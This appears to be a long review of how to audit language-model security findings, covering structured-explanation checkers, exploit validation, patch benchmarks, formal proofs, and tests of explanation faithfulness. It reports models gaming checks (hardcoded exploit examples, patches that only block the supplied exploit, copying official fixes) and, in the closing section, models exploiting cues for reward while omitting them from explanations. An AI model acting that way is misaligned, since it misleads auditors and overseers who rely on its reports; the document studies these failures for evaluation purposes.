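The flaw is in the last step, which reads memory that the function has just freed. A model that explained the function in prose gave the right verdict and the right flaw type, use-after-free. But it relied on a misleading comment, so it treated `cache_remove` as freeing the entry and identified the next line, which reads `e->refs`, as the flaw. A developer might respond by moving that line above the call, which would leave the real flaw in place. The same comment also misled a model judge that read the explanation.

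VERA makes the model fill in four blocks instead.

| Block | What it holds | What the model entered |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Pointers, their starting states and the operations on them | `e` starts allocated, `cache_remove` frees it, `e->refs` reads it |
| Trace | Possible paths and each change of state | `e` goes from allocated to freed at `cache_remove`, and the program then reads it |
| Properties | A claim about each weakness type | Use-after-free present |
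| Conclusion | The verdict and the condition that the code violates | Vulnerable, use-after-free |

The mistaken belief about `cache_remove` is now a separate entry that a program can look up. VERA checks the record for eight kinds of error. It checks for most of them with fixed rules, using a parser that breaks the source code into its grammatical parts.

| Error | What VERA looks for | Checked by |
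|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope | Variables or operations that the model invented or left out, or a wrong starting state | Rules |
| Outside assumption | Claims about other functions or conventions without support in the code | Model |
| Invented path | Trace steps on a path that the record never declares | Rules |
| Dead code | Steps inside code that can never run | Rules |
| Incomplete trace | Operations listed in the scope but missing from the trace | Rules |
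| Wrong state change | Changes that don't fit the operation, or come in the wrong order | Rules |
| Alias error | Missing aliases, or aliases with different states | Model |
| Contradictory verdict | A verdict that clashes with the recorded steps | Rules and a model |

The cache record fails three of these checks. The scope leaves out the two real calls to `free` and the log message's use of `e->name`. Nothing in the code supports the assumption that `cache_remove` frees the entry. The trace records a change to "freed" at a call that releases nothing.

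If the code for `cache_remove` were missing from the excerpt, VERA could not resolve the question. It is designed to issue a warning rather than a failure in that case, so that someone can look up the function. *RepoAudit* (2025), an auditing agent, similarly divides the work. A rule rejects any claim that a statement uses a value the program sets only later, while a model looks for contradictory conditions across functions.

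Some of VERA's rules check less than their names suggest. The path rule, as Hu and colleagues describe it, checks that every path in the trace appears in the record's own list of paths, so a model could declare a path, get its condition backwards and still pass. The dead-code rule catches only obvious cases such as `if (0)`.

### Testing the checker with planted errors

Nobody has a large collection of explanations with every mistake marked, so Hu and colleagues made one by damaging records written by Claude Sonnet 5. They deleted operations, reversed state changes, added unsupported assumptions or flipped the verdict. Such changes are much easier to make in fixed fields than in prose. This gave 2,768 damaged records across five weakness types.

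For each check, they measured the share of relevant planted errors it caught (recall) and how often it reported an error when they had planted a different kind (false-positive rate). They ran the same test on model judges that read the same records and carried out all eight checks without fixed rules. The ranges below cover the weakness types. For the two checks that VERA leaves to a model, the ranges show VERA's results with GPT-4.1.

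| Error | VERA recall | VERA false positives | Mistral Large alone, recall | Mistral Large alone, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope | 53–68% | 0% | 98–100% | 0–2% |
| Outside assumption | 20–47% | 4–9% | 90–100% | 0–9% |
| Invented path | 100% | 0% | 99–100% | 9–26% |
| Dead code | 44–91% | 0% | 100% | 15–22% |
| Incomplete trace | 59–71% | 0% | 94–100% | 0–1% |
| Wrong state change | 100% | 1–5% | 100% | 0–1% |
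| Alias error | 17–33% | 3–8% | 50–100% | 1–6% |
| Contradictory verdict | 100% | 0–2% | 89–100% | 14–19% |

VERA caught every planted error of three kinds: invented paths, wrong state changes and contradictory verdicts. Rules are well suited to catching such errors. For example, changing a verdict from "vulnerable" to "safe" without changing the rest of the record creates a contradiction that a few lines of code can find.

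VERA did poorly at detecting outside assumptions and aliases when it used GPT-4.1, and with DeepSeek-V3 it caught only about half of the planted assumptions. Hu and colleagues conclude that neither check is reliable. With Mistral Large, however, VERA caught 90–100% of the assumptions with at most 12% false positives, so performance depends heavily on the model. The alias results are especially uncertain because the recall figures, such as 17%, 25%, 33% and 50%, appear to come from only a handful of cases.

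Hu and colleagues also say that VERA matches or beats the model-only judges on every check that relies mainly on rules. VERA clearly beats GPT-4.1 on most of these checks, but Mistral Large does much better than VERA on wrong scope and incomplete traces, with almost no false positives. They explain that Mistral scores well because it flags too much, which fits its results on invented paths, dead code and verdicts but not on these two checks. The paper's text also gives VERA a recall of 91.5% for incomplete traces, but the figures in its results table range from 59% to 71%, and no average of them could be that high. Going by the table, a good model judge can notice omissions once it has a structured record, so much of the benefit may come from the record rather than the rules.

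VERA's low false-positive rates result partly from how the test was designed. Hu and colleagues preferred to start from records in which the checker had found no error, and they discounted existing errors. A fixed rule that has passed a record will usually pass it again after someone changes an unrelated part. The test shows that VERA's rules seldom react to unrelated damage, but not how often they wrongly flag an ordinary record.

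### What the flags on ordinary records are worth

The paper claims that model judges miss 87% of the reasoning flaws VERA detects. This figure counts every VERA flag as a real flaw. It also compares results from two different texts, because the judge read ordinary prose explanations while VERA read records in its own format. If a model entered a false state change in the record but didn't mention it in the prose, the judge could not have detected it.

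The 87% can't refer to whole records either, so it probably counts individual flags. Depending on the judge model, VERA and the judge both reported an error in 20–38% of records and disagreed on 55–72%. Even if VERA reported the error in every disagreement, the judge would have missed only 59–78% of the records VERA flagged.

The judge's instructions greatly affected the result. Mistral Large reported an incomplete trace in 11% of cases when asked one general question about the prose, and in 97% when it had to check for eight kinds of error one by one. Neither number can be taken as the true rate, and any claim about what model judges miss depends heavily on which of the two prompts they were given.

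The agreement figures imply that VERA's rules flagged between 91% and 93% of the records in this comparison. At that rate, an auditor with a hundred explanations would see more than ninety flagged as containing an error somewhere, which is little help in deciding what to read first.

Nor do the flags separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

| Error | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
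| Wrong scope | 51% | 48% |
| Invented path | 23% | 22% |
| Incomplete trace | 31% | 31% |
| Wrong state change | 39% | 39% |
| Contradictory verdict | 64% | 59% |

Hu and colleagues take this to mean that models are often right for the wrong reasons. That may well be true, since Lu's team found mismatched root causes behind correct verdicts. But the same pattern would appear if many flags were irrelevant to the verdict. For example, the scope rule requires the record to list every relevant pointer and operation in the excerpt, so a model can fail it by omitting a pointer that is not involved in the flaw.

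Research on reasoning traces suggests that errors irrelevant to the final answer can be very common. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, mapped which steps led to which others in 1,260 answers to maths, science and debate questions. They found that 79.6% of the reasoning models' erroneous steps never fed into the final answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. A finished security record should contain fewer abandoned attempts than a raw trace, so its share of irrelevant errors is probably lower. An auditor would still want to know whether the verdict depends on the faulty entry, and most of VERA's checks don't address that.

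Some flags are easy to confirm with a text search. In one record about an unreleased resource, for example, the model listed a call to `nullify(image)` that doesn't exist in the source. Flags for contradictory verdicts are much harder to confirm. VERA flagged a contradictory verdict in about 60% of records. When Hu and colleagues had three models list any errors they found in 3,000 ordinary records, GPT-4.1 reported 152 such contradictions, Mistral Large 422 and DeepSeek-V3 2,205. GPT-4.1 had caught at least 86% of the planted contradictions, so it can detect blatant ones. Perhaps those in ordinary records are subtler, or perhaps VERA counts things that a reader wouldn't call contradictions.

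To settle this, people would have to read a sample of flagged records and decide whether each flag is right and whether it matters. Hu and colleagues report no such check. Their two experts audited prose explanations, and models supplied the error labels for the 3,000 records. Until someone does this check, VERA's flags are best treated as places to look for errors.

### Steps that name what they depend on

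DAGVUL, the training method from Lu and colleagues, structures the model's reasoning as a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of steps joined by arrows that never loop back. Some steps state facts from the code. Others draw inferences, and each of these must cite the earlier steps it relies on and name the kind of analysis it uses. The final steps conclude either that a flaw exists or that a safeguard works.

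For MITRE's array function, such an explanation might run as follows:

1. The function reads `array[index]`.
2. The check before the read requires only that `index` is less than `len`.
3. A negative index can reach the read (from steps 1 and 2).
4. The function is vulnerable to an out-of-bounds read (from step 3).

An auditor who finds that step 2 is false knows that steps 3 and 4 have lost their support. VERA's list of errors doesn't show which later steps lose their support when an earlier one is false.

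Lu and colleagues first trained small models on 8,157 examples in this format. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training favours those that score well. The score has two parts. A rule checks that every line of reasoning leads to a conclusion, and a model judge, DeepSeek-R1, checks that the conclusion matches the known root cause.

The results below are for Qwen3-8B on 114 functions, half of them vulnerable, with no hint about the weakness type. The counts were calculated from the published percentages. A flaw is treated as found only if the model gave the right cause.

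| Version | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning, trained on examples | 49 of 57 | 46 |
| Graph format, trained on examples | 32 of 57 | 12 |
| Full DAGVUL | 33 of 57 | 3 |
| DAGVUL without the structure reward | 33 of 57 | 12 |
| DAGVUL without the root-cause reward | 20 of 42 | 5 |

Full DAGVUL reached a precision of 91.67% (33 of its 36 counted alarms were right), but its recall was only 57.89%. The model trained on ordinary reasoning found 16 more flaws but also raised 43 more false alarms. DAGVUL would probably suit a team with little time to investigate alarms, but a team that wants to clear code for release should worry about the 24 flaws it missed or misexplained.

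The structure reward, which looks only at the shape of the argument, seems to have removed nine false alarms without reducing the number of flaws found. The effect was smaller on the other base model, a version of Llama 3.1, where precision rose from 71% to 76%. The last row of the table is harder to interpret because Lu and colleagues leave out answers without a readable conclusion, which an auditor would treat as failures. The percentages imply that only 73 of the 114 answers counted for that version. Full DAGVUL on Qwen3-8B, when given a hint about the weakness type, appears to have been scored on just 76.

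Asking for the format without training a model to use it had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 score rose from 70.7% to 74.6% with the basic prompt but fell from 71.1% to 68.4% with the hint.

Neither part of the reward checks whether the intermediate steps are correct. The rule would accept a false statement about the code as long as a later step relied on it, and the judge evaluates only the conclusion. A citation such as "from steps 1 and 2" shows the auditor what to check, but someone still has to read the code and decide whether the inference holds.

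### Sound steps, written afterwards

A model may settle on its verdict before writing any of the steps, even though both formats put the verdict last and make it look like the result of those steps. Suppose a model sees a call to `free` followed by a log message, recognises a familiar pattern and immediately settles on "vulnerable". It could then fill in VERA's four blocks correctly, with the real calls to `free` and the real use of `e->name`. Every check would pass and the record would hold up as an argument about the code, but it would not accurately describe how the model reached its verdict.

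DAGVUL's training data shows that a model can write sound derivations even when it starts with the answer. Lu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the known root cause and asked for reasoning that led to it. They discarded responses that repeated the wording too closely, then had the model turn the rest into graphs. Two of the researchers reviewed 200 of the graphs and found none invalid.

The stated links between steps are no more reliable as a guide to what influenced the model. Lee and colleagues compared the links they found in the text with a measure of influence inside a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, as it solved maths problems. The measure hides an earlier step from the model and records how much the predicted wording of a later step changes. It matched the links in the text barely better than picking the nearest preceding steps did. Distance between steps distorts the measure, which may explain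 the poor match. Either way, reading the record more carefully won't show whether the cited steps led the model to its verdict.

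## Validating an exploit example, and what to check when there is none

When a finding includes an exploit example, an auditor can run it and watch what the program does, without trusting the model's account of the code. A successful run shows that at least one input makes this copy of the program misbehave. It does not show what caused the misbehaviour or whether an attacker could supply that input.

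### How a detector catches a bad read

C programs often keep running after they read memory they shouldn't, so an index of −1 passed to MITRE's array function may go unnoticed. Auditors therefore build the program with a memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer. The compiler adds a check before each read and write, and the detector keeps a map of the bytes that the program may currently use. It puts a forbidden gap on each side of an array and keeps released memory off limits for a while. An index of −1 lands in the gap, so the detector stops the program and prints the type of error and the chain of function calls that led to it. If the program had already released the memory, the detector also prints where the release happened.

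The detector's report can expose a wrong explanation even when the exploit example works. An example that triggered the flaw in `get_conn_text` would most likely produce a report of a bad read at `strncpy`, although the model's explanation attributed the flaw to `sprintf`. For `evict_entry`, the cache function that Hu's team used to illustrate VERA, the detector would report a read in the log message and an earlier call to `free`, whereas the model's explanation was that `cache_remove` released the entry.

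Detectors also miss errors. A large negative index can skip the gap before the array and land in another array that the program is allowed to read, and AddressSanitizer reports nothing. It also reports nothing when a program shows one customer another customer's invoices, since every read may be within bounds.

### Questions to ask about a successful run

The easiest check is to rebuild the program from its original source and run the example there. An example may work only because the model changed a setting or edited a file while preparing it. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) give each of their 112 historical bugs a sealed environment with a fixed version of the source. They run the example ten times when they test a repair, because a flaw that depends on timing may not appear on every run. A pasted log is no substitute for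 a run, because it can be fabricated. For example, someone sent the maintainers of curl fabricated debugger output.

The auditor then has to check whether the program failed in the way and at the place described in the finding. Many programs correctly exit with an error code when they receive a malformed file. Le and colleagues wrote their scripts to count only crashes associated with the vulnerability and to ignore ordinary error exits.

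If a repaired version of the code exists, the next check is whether the example triggers the failure in the old version and not in the new one. A new finding has no official repair, but the auditor can make the change proposed in the explanation and run the example again. Suppose the only change proposed for MITRE's function is a lower limit on the index. With that limit added, the detector would still report a bad read, now in the error branch, which would show that the explanation covered only part of a real defect.

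A crash that disappears after a code change is weaker evidence than one that persists, because any change that keeps the program from reaching the faulty line will also stop the crash. If an exploit example still works after an official fix, the fix may be at fault. *P2Patch* (2026), a study of automated repair, keeps a separate set of exploit examples for cases in which the official fix leaves a demonstrated gap.

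An example should also exercise the real program. *PoC-Gym* (2026) looked at how model-written examples go wrong even when the model has a correct description of the flaw. In the failures it calls "hardcoded", the model writes the expected outcome into the example, so the example reports success without triggering the flaw in the project's code. Other examples treat normal behavior as proof of an attack, for instance by checking for a file that the program would have created anyway.

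JavaScript objects inherit properties from a shared template. In a flaw called prototype pollution, a package lets an outsider alter that template. An exploit example that alters the template directly, without going through the package, does not show that the package has the flaw. *PoCGen* (2025), a system for JavaScript packages, therefore applies a strict rule that treats an example as a false positive if the template appears in an assignment or a function call.

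An attacker may be unable to trigger even a genuine failure. All 62 Go examples in Le's collection are small programs that call the library under test, and the researchers wrote 37 of them by hand because they had no published example to use. This is a fair way to test a library, but the auditor still has to find out whether any application passes an outsider's data to the function, which is the reachability problem from MITRE's array example.

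Finally, the result has to cross a security boundary, meaning that someone gains an ability they should not have. A server crash counts if a stranger can cause it by sending a message, because the server goes down for all its users, but an editor crash that its owner causes by mistyping a setting does not, because it harms nobody else. *Antiproof* (2026) uses a different test for each kind of gain: running code on the target machine, reading arbitrary files, making a server send requests for the attacker, getting past a login, and denying service to others. These tests need a realistic setup. If the program depends on special hardware or another company's login service, a poor imitation can produce both false positives and false negatives, so the researchers review the tests and environments by hand.

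### How many confirmed examples hold up

*SmartPoC* (2025) reports the most encouraging figures. It turns bug reports about smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) into exploit examples. A model adds run-time checks to each example, and whether the system confirms the bug depends on the results. In a stricter review, experts upheld 98.32% of the confirmations in one collection and 98.65% in another.

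That rate may not carry over to an ordinary batch of model findings. One of the two collections consisted of reports from expert audits, most of which were presumably right, so the system had fewer false reports to confirm by mistake. The percentages also leave out real bugs for which the system never produced a working example. *SmartPoC* warns that a model could pass by redefining a key function of the target or avoiding the intended route through the code, and that its design reduces this risk but does not remove it.

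### Validation before a report goes out

Some deployed systems now run such checks before a maintainer sees a report. Anthropic announced its OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects, in October 2026. radare2, a tool for taking compiled programs apart, was one of the first projects to apply, and its maintainer received 372 reports two weeks later. According to *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), the scanner builds radare2 with AddressSanitizer, runs it, constructs examples and verifies the findings. The reports contained the example, the AddressSanitizer log, steps to reproduce the crash, the weakness type and an explanation. The maintainer could test every report and spotted no false positives.

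This is good evidence that the crashes were real, especially because it comes from the person who had to deal with them. It is less clear how many of the 372 an attacker could use. Many may matter, because people use radare2 to open untrusted files. The maintainer tested the examples, but the account doesn't record how often the written explanations led to the right repair.

OpenAI's programme relies more on people. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) says the security company assigned dozens of engineers to work with open-source maintainers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The first week turned up hundreds of bugs and led to 64 proposed code changes and 51 issue reports across 19 projects. Trail of Bits presents the work as a response to the large volume of model findings, which maintainers must sort into real vulnerabilities and "plausible-sounding false positives". Engineers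 can judge reachability and severity, which a crash log can't establish, but their time is limited.

### The repair as a further test

A patch based on an explanation also tests that explanation. If the exploit example still works after the patch, something in the explanation was wrong or missing. If the example stops working, the explanation may still be wrong, because a model can stop the crash without finding its root cause. Meta (2025) lists finding the root cause as a separate step between reading a crash trace and changing the code.

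Le and colleagues measured how often this may happen, using 112 bugs from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. Each patch had to pass four checks: the program builds, the example no longer crashes it, the project's existing tests pass, and the tests the developers added with their own fix pass. They ran three generations of Claude with the same agent software.

| Model | Stops the crash | Passes existing tests | Passes the developers' new tests |
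|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash in 101 of the 112 cases, but 33 of those 101 patches (32.7%) failed the developers' new tests. The existing tests caught few of the problems.

Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, a news report on the study, explains that a patch can block the path to the crash without fixing the flaw. Some of the 33 patches probably did this, but the study's main example shows a different problem, a patch that rejects valid input. PHP's `range()` function builds a list between two endpoints. To decide whether both endpoints were text, it added up internal code numbers for their types, but a decimal number and an array gave the same total as two pieces of text, so the function treated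 the array as text and crashed. The developers replaced the arithmetic with a direct check of the types. An alternative patch raised an error just before the dangerous step unless both endpoints were text. This also stopped the crash, but it rejected a decimal number paired with a digit in quotation marks, which PHP is supposed to accept.

The alternative patch closes the unsafe read but breaks a feature. The 32.7% therefore includes both patches that miss the root cause and patches that change the program's behaviour, and Le and colleagues don't separate the two. Both matter to someone about to ship the patch, but a missed root cause matters more to someone testing an explanation.

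Their more revealing experiment tested the effect of showing models the exploit example. In the 62 Go cases, the example was readable source code. When Sonnet 4.0 could read it, the number of patches that stopped the crash rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. In the 25 C and C++ cases, the example was usually an opaque file, and showing it to the model made no difference: 23 patches stopped the crash and 9 passed the tests either way. These are single runs, so small differences may be chance, but the Go results suggest that an example mainly helps a model write a patch that blocks that example.

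A correct patch doesn't prove that the model understood the bug either. In one of Le's trial runs with web access left on, an agent downloaded the official fix within its first four actions after reading the bug description, and its patch passed every check. When a patch is copied this way, passing the checks is evidence for the official developers' diagnosis but not for the model's explanation.

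One remedy is to withhold some examples from the system that writes the patch. *P2Patch* scores repairs on 324 withheld exploit examples for 101 CVEs, with up to 14 for a single flaw. A patch that only detects one input should fail on the other examples of the same flaw.

### The dispute over six complex vulnerabilities

In August 2026, the research group of the password-manager company 1Password published a much less encouraging result. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious flaws in software that included Google Chrome, the Linux kernel and the Exim mail server. They chose flaws disclosed between March and May 2026 so that the models were unlikely to have seen the official fixes in training. Each official fix also had to span several files, functions or code paths. They counted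 a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and made no erroneous change to the program's behaviour.

noze's *Model-generated patches* gives the results for 6,080 patches:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and left behaviour alone | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed behaviour | 20.1% |
| Failed to fix the flaw, or added a new one | 53.9% |

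1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* reports 6,480 generated patches in total. The study excluded patches for which the model had tried to look up the official fix, which probably explains the other 400.

Trail of Bits objected to the study in September. Its main points, as summarised in Wheeler's guide for developers, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, were that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work, and that the study used default reasoning settings when higher ones were available. Trail of Bits also counted the patches that blocked the supplied exploit, leaving out cases where a model appeared to have used the official fix, and got 2,634 of 3,067, or 86%.

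The 26% and 86% figures can both be right because they measure different things. 1Password's 26% excludes patches that fixed the flaw but changed the program's behaviour, and including them raises the figure to 46.1%. The Trail of Bits count, which gives 86%, covers only about half as many patches and tests only whether one known attack still works. In MITRE's array function, for example, a patch that rejects an index of exactly −1 would block an exploit example that uses −1, but an attacker could switch to −2. A patch can also block the example by disabling a feature or adding a new flaw elsewhere. Wheeler notes that Trail of Bits itself considers 86% far too generous as a measure of full repair.

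Some of the patches 1Password counted as successful may be shallow repairs. According to noze, more than a third of the successful patches block the exploit example without fixing the root cause. If "successful" refers to the 26.0%, fewer than about 17% of all the patches removed the root cause without changing the program's behaviour.

The reliability of these numbers depends partly on the grading. Two models graded each patch, including the one that had written it, and 1Password averaged their scores. The graders could compare a patch with the official fix, which helps, but model judges miss omissions and can accept text that is plausible but wrong. The Trail of Bits count is probably more reliable because it is based on whether an attack worked, though it measures a less important property than the 1Password scores do.

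The objection about wrong instructions is fair if the aim is to measure how well models can repair code. But the results from Lu's team suggest that an auditor may unknowingly give a repair tool the wrong root cause. 1Password replied that it had meant to model plausible constraints, including incorrect information about the root cause. The runs with incorrect root causes are the most interesting part of the study for judging the value of explanations, but the headline average mixes them with runs in which the models had good information.

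Both sides also have interests in the outcome. Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, and the 1Password paper criticises two patches from that programme. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, writes that all three 1Password researchers had worked at Trail of Bits, as Hussain had. Hussain also found arithmetic errors in the paper and a claim of "very little prior work" despite existing benchmarks. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a polemical post, reasonably points out that the study never measured how often human developers would have succeeded. That omission matters more to a team choosing between a model and a person than to a reviewer deciding whether to merge a model's patch.

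*PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark from outside the dispute, gives a result between the two figures. It first reports that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of 300 tasks on an older benchmark that tests each patch against a single supplied example, which shows how easy this usual check has become. *PatchBench* then uses 213 tasks of its own, with measures against memorised fixes and stricter checks on security and normal behaviour. According to Wheeler, the best agent solved 59% of them, and 67 were not solved by any agent. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the whole drop from 97.3% can't be attributed to stricter checking.

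Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports that models correctly repaired about 45 of a fixed set of 63 vulnerabilities in early 2026, up from 33 in 2025.

### When there is no example

A missing exploit example is weak evidence that code is safe. The model may have run out of time, failed to build the program, lacked the hardware it needed, or tried the wrong inputs. For example, a test that tried only non-negative numbers would miss the Android audio driver bug that Li, Zhou and colleagues describe, because triggering it requires a negative number.

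The radare2 reports show that code can still have many bugs after new reports stop arriving. The project's maintainer had used static analysis and fuzzing for years, and earlier in 2026 he had fixed all the bugs that OpenAI's Daybreak programme reported to him. The 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner came after that.

Automated tools rarely detect flaws that don't crash a program or otherwise disrupt it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with flaws of this kind, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work, such as a rule that only an account's owner may change its password. To validate such a finding, an auditor has to write the rule down and then test whether the program breaks it. Anthropic tried four ways of using models to find these bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.

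If a finding of "vulnerable" has no example, the auditor has to go back to checking its claims against the code. If a finding of "safe" cites clean test runs, the auditor can at least check what the tests covered. A fuzzer that never reached the array read can't have tested it, and one that did reach it may have tried only valid positions.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A verdict of "safe" covers every possible input, so no number of test runs can establish it, but a machine-checked proof can. Someone states precisely what the code must do, a person or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. As with proof-carrying code, the auditor has to trust only the checker.

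For MITRE's array function, the statement could be that the function never reads outside the array, whatever index the caller passes. Nobody could prove this for the original function or for the version with only the lower limit added, because an index of −1 makes both read out of bounds. A model might write a fluent explanation of why either version is safe, but a sound checker would reject any attempted proof.

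Until recently, such proofs took experts years, so few projects had them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small piece of code that passes an input to part of the library. Anthropic turned the expected outcome of the test into a formal statement covering all inputs up to a size limit, for Claude to prove. The kernel of Rocq, an established proof checker, checked the result.

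According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show only that the compiled test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code).

| The proofs cover | They do not cover |
|---|---|
| 239 fuzz-test entry points | Library functions that those tests never call |
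| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong results that trip no assertion |
| Single-threaded programs with all their code in one file | Programs with several threads, or ones that load libraries as they run |
| A model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, with a fixed amount of memory | Builds for other processors, and faults in real hardware |

The claim is therefore much narrower than "these 123 libraries are secure", but within its scope it is stronger than anything a clean fuzzing run or a written explanation can offer. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total. No person could review that much text, and the checker makes human review of it unnecessary.

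The work is also some of the best evidence against trusting clean test runs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to change the code before it could prove anything, the proof applies only to the changed version, so an auditor whose product still contains the old code can't rely on it. Anthropic is also publishing statements Claude could not prove. These are unresolved, because a failed proof attempt doesn't show that a bug exists.

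The processor matters because the proofs concern compiled instructions, which differ between types of chip. Proving things about compiled instructions removes the need to assume that the compiler made no mistakes. But most servers and many laptops use x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers a complete 64-bit x86 program running on Linux. The companies involved believe it is the first of its kind.

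With a machine-checked proof, the auditor has to examine the statement that the checker accepted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to state and what to assume. They are right, though they work for a company that sells verification services and so have a reason to stress this. Someone who assumes that callers pass only valid positions can prove MITRE's original function safe. The checker would accept the proof, but the function would still be dangerous in any program where a caller passes −1.

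A formal statement can also fail to match the software it is supposed to describe, and tests can help find such mismatches. OpenNET describes another part of Anthropic's work, an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal account of how Python behaves. Anthropic ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the interpreter and standard Python. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases. The proof couldn't have revealed those differences because it compares the interpreter only with the formal account.

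## Testing whether an explanation reports what drove the verdict

An explanation can describe the code correctly and still misreport why the model gave its verdict. For example, the comment "unsafe, fix later" might prompt a model to give a true account of the flaw in MITRE's array function. A model that had noticed the missing check itself could write the same explanation, so closer reading won't show which of the two happened. Finding out whether the comment influenced the verdict takes an experiment, such as removing the comment and asking again.

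Researchers use four main tests.

| Test | What the researcher does | What counts against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added cue | Adds something that favours one answer | The answer moves to the cued one, and the explanation doesn't mention the cue |
| Altered reasoning | Shortens, edits or replaces the reasoning | The answer stays the same |
| Named factor | Changes the factor that the explanation cites | The verdict stays the same |
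| Internal measurement | Examines the model's internal activity | The activity points to another cause, or to a decision made before the reasoning began |

### Adding a cue

In a cue test, a researcher asks a model a question, notes the answer, and asks again with a cue that favours a different answer. The researcher counts only the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer. The disclosure rate is the share of those cases in which the explanation mentions the cue.

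Suppose a model calls 200 functions safe. Someone adds the comment "unsafe, fix later" to each, and the model now calls 40 of them vulnerable. If the explanations for 12 of those 40 functions mention the comment, the disclosure rate is 12/40, or 30%. The rate excludes the 160 functions whose verdicts didn't change.

Some verdicts would have changed without the comment, because models don't always give the same answer twice. If 10 of the 200 functions switch to "vulnerable" on a second run without the comment, the comment probably caused only about 30 of the 40 changes. The rate would then be 12/30, or 40%, assuming that all 12 mentions belong to those 30. This problem is worse for security verdicts than for multiple-choice questions with four options, because a random change from "safe" always lands on the cued answer, "vulnerable", whereas with four options it does so only about a third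 of the time.

If adding a cue changes the verdict across repeated runs and the explanations don't mention it, that is good evidence that they left out something that mattered. A high disclosure rate is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because it covers only the cue tested. A model's explanations may disclose the influence of code comments but omit that of a claim about the code's author or a note from another tool.

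Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) established the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these shifted models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). A model that learned to exploit cues for reward during further training mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

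### Twelve open models, two ways of judging

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU and GPQA Diamond benchmarks. The cues written into the prompts all pointed to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases, the model changed its answer to the one the cue favoured.

Young then measured disclosure in two ways. First, Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning in each trace depended on the cue. Second, Young counted any trace containing certain keywords, such as a reference to what the professor said, as disclosing the cue, and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three models. The overall disclosure rate was 69.7% with the first method and 82.6% with the second.

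| Cue | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A metadata tag contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Only the Claude Sonnet 4 column supports Young's conclusion that models are least open about social pressure, meaning their own earlier answers and expert opinion. By the keyword method, models disclosed expert opinion more than any other cue. The results for individual models also don't support Young's claim that the relative rankings are stable across the two methods. Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think moves from third to ninth.

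The two methods can disagree on a common kind of trace, in which the model notes that the professor favours B, works through the question, and concludes that the answer is B. The keyword method counts this as disclosure, while a judge looking for dependence on the cue may not. Counting mentions is probably more useful to an auditor, who can then remove the cue and run the model again.

Young's most relevant result for auditors is that reasoning traces mentioned the cue much more often than final answers did. In a rougher keyword count, the rates were about 87.5% for traces and 28.6% for final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, they were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but it could be brevity, because a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of what the trace contains. Either way, the final answer, which is the explanation an auditor normally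 receives, is less likely than the trace to mention the cue.

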